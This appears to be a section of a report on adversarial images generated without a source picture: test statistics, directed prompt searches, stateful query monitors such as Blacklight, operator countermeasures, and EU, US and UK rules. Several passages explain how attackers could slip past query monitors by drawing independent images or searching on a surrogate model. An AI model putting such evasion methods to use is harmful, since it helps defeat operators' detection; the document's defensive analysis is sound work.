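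Checking by hand whether test images are valid is slow. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a program that learns to do this from people's judgements. It was at least 12.9% more accurate on average than the methods it was compared with. However, it relies on comparing pairs of images, and these measures suit altered photographs better than images made from noise.

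### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a classifier fails on a share p of the images that a generator makes. The chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the limit is just under 0.1%. If one image fails, it rises to about 0.16%. Invalid images don't count as tests, so if people reject 300 of the 3,000 and none of the remaining 2,700 fail, the limit is about 0.11%.

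The same equation gives an attacker's chance of success. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an attacker who draws 3,000 images has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a failure rate below about 0.0017%, and showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 175,000 tests without a failure.

Even that result would apply only to images sampled the way the developer sampled them. Suppose the classifier always misses stop signs half covered in snow at dusk, and one test image in 5,000 shows such a scene. A random test of 3,000 images has a 55% chance of including none. The overall failure rate is 0.02%, so the statistical limit is correct, but an attacker who asks the generator for snow at dusk succeeds every time. Developers therefore need a directed search as well as a random test. The directed search is better at finding such a weakness, but finding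 nothing does not establish a limit on the failure rate.

Repeated testing also weakens the result. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the developer's repairs don't lower it, each new batch of 3,000 images has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten batches passes is about 40%. A developer should therefore report every round and keep a final set of test images that it never uses for repairs.

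Models can perform very differently on images found by a directed search than on a standard benchmark. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models, partly on generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. They evolved the image prompts over eight generations to find ones whose images a classifier often misclassified, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". The selected prompts caused errors more than 84% of the time. The CLIP models' accuracy on the resulting images was 38.25%.

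Versions of CLIP trained to resist small perturbations often did worse than ordinary CLIP on natural variation. Their accuracy was 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached. SigLIP2, a newer model family, did best overall. A developer who chooses a model only for its resistance to pixel changes could therefore end up with one that is easier to fool with new images.

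The 84% describes the worst prompts the search could find, so it is weak evidence about ordinary pictures of dogs. Jia and colleagues also report no human check of what the generated images show. They used a CLIP score to keep the pictures close to the intended animal, so CLIP's mistakes may have affected both the choice of images and the results.

### Monitoring queries

Once a classifier is in service, its operator can look for the long run of similar images that many black-box attacks require. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing each user's recent queries and comparing every new one with them. A neural network E turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar lists. The monitor then computes the average distance from the new image x to its k nearest earlier queries:

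d(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖.

If d(x) is below a threshold, the operator treats the query as part of an attack and can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images. They measure success by how many accounts an attacker would need, since opening each one takes money or effort.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that compares queries across all accounts. The program rounds pixel values coarsely, computes a hash for each short run of pixels and keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. It flags a new image if about half of its hashes match those of an earlier one. In tests, it detected all five attacks before any succeeded, usually within a few queries. When it rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

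All five attacks had to end near a source image, so their queries resembled each other. As Li and colleagues allowed larger changes to the image, Blacklight's detection rate fell to 40% for two of the attacks and stayed at 100% for the other three.

Whether these monitors can detect a source-free attack depends on how the attacker searches. Estimating a gradient around one latent code produces many nearly identical images. Blacklight might well flag these, though there seem to be no published tests of this. Images drawn independently should rarely have matching fingerprints, and an attacker who searches on a surrogate sends the target only the final image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect attacks made without querying the target.

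*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check, because flagging queries only for being similar causes false alarms when, for example, a surveillance camera sends many nearly identical frames. Its monitor first finds groups of similar queries, then checks whether the classifier's scores depend on earlier scores, as they do when an attacker chooses each image in response to the last result. The monitor detected all the attacks in the paper's main tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of ordinary sequences, compared with 42% for an earlier monitor.

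The second check could in principle reveal a source-free search, because the score for the wrong label would tend to rise even if the pictures looked different. But Lee and colleagues apply it only to queries that have already passed the similarity check, and they too assume that the attacker starts from a clean image. Adaptive attackers have defeated several similar monitors.

### Other signals and responses

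An operator can combine query monitoring with other measures, none of which needs an original image.

| Measure | Signal | Response | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | An account sends unusually many images | Slow or block the account | An attack that needs few queries |
| Coarser outputs | None, since this only withholds information | Return a label without scores | An attack that uses labels alone or a surrogate |
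| Second classifier | The two models give different labels | Hold the image for a person | An image that fools both in the same way |
| Label frequencies | A label becomes much more or less common | Check recent images with that label | A single image or a slow trickle |
| Sampled human audit | A person disagrees with the classifier | Correct the label and look for similar images | Rare attacks outside the sample |
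| Logs | A pattern emerges after a complaint | Trace related images and accounts | Errors that nobody reports |
| Fallback mode | An alarm, a low score or conflicting evidence | Switch to a slower, safer procedure | A confident error with no conflicting evidence |
| Incident report | Someone recognises harm or a near miss | Preserve the evidence and warn other operators | An attack that looks like an ordinary mistake |

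Rate limits help most when the classifier rarely fails. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an attacker limited to 100 images a day would need 30 days for a 95% chance of success, or three days with ten accounts. At the 28% error rate that ResNet-50 showed on generated images, the attacker would usually succeed within ten queries.

Withholding the scores hides near misses, but it doesn't stop someone who generates independent images and keeps any that get the wrong label. It can also inconvenience honest users, who may need the scores to decide which results to check.

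A second classifier is most useful if its developers used different training data and a different design. NatADiff images made with one ResNet-50 fooled eight other classifiers 64.3% of the time on average. In a similar attack, a second classifier would label about 36% of the images correctly and so disagree with the first. Sometimes both would give wrong but different labels, which would also raise an alarm. Checking disagreements adds work, since two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of ordinary images.

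Monitoring how often a classifier assigns each label is better at detecting large numbers of adversarial images than single ones. Suppose a service checks 10,000 images a day and usually labels 2% of them as spam. The daily count of 200 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 14, so the operator might investigate any change of more than three standard deviations, or 42 images. The operator would then notice 500 harmless pictures designed to be labelled as spam, but not 20 spam pictures that pass as harmless.

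Human audits can find confident errors that trigger no alarm, but random samples rarely contain an attack. If 100 of a million uploads are attacks, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 checks. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing more images from new accounts or from decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, but they still need a random sample to measure the overall error rate.

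Logs should record the model version, the scores and the image as the classifier received it. Storing complete images creates privacy risks, which Chen and colleagues reduce by keeping only encoded versions. An investigator can search the encoded versions for similar queries but cannot run them through a repaired classifier. A car's log should also include the original camera frames, because a photograph taken later may not reproduce the distance and light.

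A fallback mode should be safe even if an attacker triggers it on purpose. A hospital can return to reading scans in order of arrival, with a separate route for patients whom bedside staff consider urgent. A platform can delay posts from new accounts while reviewers catch up. But a fallback that stops the whole service could let a few suspicious images do more damage than the errors it was meant to prevent.

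When someone reports a possible attack, the operator first needs people to agree on what the image shows. If the classifier was wrong, investigators can search the logs for related images and generate more pictures of the same object and setting. A high error rate on those pictures points to a general weakness, and the classifier needs retraining. If the new pictures cause few errors, blocking the original image may be enough for now. The developer should add the confirmed failure to the permanent tests, but also needs new images to show that the repair works beyond that one case.

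### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, security measures must address, where appropriate, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This covers images made from noise, because the wording does not require the attacker to have altered an existing image.

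It is less clear whether the phrase covers an image that an attacker merely selected after noticing that the classifier misclassified it. The same article separately requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and this requirement should cover such images whatever the attacker intended. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from natural causes of error.

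As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A system on the market before the new requirements apply to it can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company could therefore keep selling an old diagnostic classifier after August 2028 without meeting Article 15. It might also hesitate to make a major repair if that would end the exemption.

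The Omnibus also narrowed the rules on which product components count as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, explains that AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A mistake by software that sorts X-rays by urgency can delay the treatment of a collapsed lung, even though the software may look like an efficiency tool.

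Article 15 mostly does not apply directly to cars. Separate laws for cars and certain other products will eventually include corresponding requirements. Article 15 also does not generally cover a platform's moderation classifier, because content moderation is not one of the listed high-risk areas.

The standard meant to explain Article 15's security requirements is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", which leaves out many source-free attacks. A second term, "model evasion", covers attacks that alter a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, however the attacker makes those inputs, so it should include source-free attacks. But a developer who read only the first definition might test only small pixel changes. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists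 January 2027 as the publication date, so there may still be time to make the definitions consistent.

### Rules for cars, medical devices and platforms

Other rules already apply, but most concern security or illegal content in general and do not mention generated adversarial images.

| Rule | What it covers | Start date | Is an attack without a source image covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | July 2024 for all new cars in the EU | Possibly, as a relevant risk |
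| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles (voluntary) | Published December 2024 | Covers the resulting error more clearly than the attack |
| Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Cybersecurity of connected medical devices | March 2023 | Probably, as a security vulnerability |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | February 2024 in full | Yes, if it spreads illegal content or manipulates the service |
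| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal and harmful content online | March 2025 for illegal-content duties | Yes, if the content is illegal |

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess a list of known threats and any other relevant risks, and to monitor for and respond to attacks. A printed adversarial sign may or may not count as a cyber threat, since the attacker never connects to the car's electronics, and a carmaker that considered only hacked networks could miss it. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI safety in road vehicles, is useful because a dangerous misreading is a safety problem whether an attacker or bad weather caused it.

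In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of connected medical devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities after sale. Draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025, goes further and describes evasion as crafting or modifying inputs to deceive a model. "Crafting" would include making a scan without a source image. FDA guidance is not binding, and the section 524B requirements apply to device makers, so they do not stop a hospital from leaving its image archive exposed.

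Online safety laws focus on what users can see and how platforms manage the risk. Illegal material remains illegal even if a generator made it without an original image. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks, reduce them and undergo audits. The EU also made these steps the starting point for assessing AI built into those platforms. Neither the Digital Services Act nor the UK's Online Safety Act sets a minimum detection rate for moderation classifiers. The UK regulator's codes recommend fingerprint matching for some services, but this does not catch newly generated images.

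Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including general systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban restricts who may supply or use the generator and doesn't set a standard for a platform's classifier. It also limits testing, although the Omnibus allows legitimate tests of whether an AI system complies with the ban where national law permits them. A company that wants to make such images to test its moderation classifier cannot assume that this exception applies, and may have to rely on tests by authorities that can lawfully handle the material.
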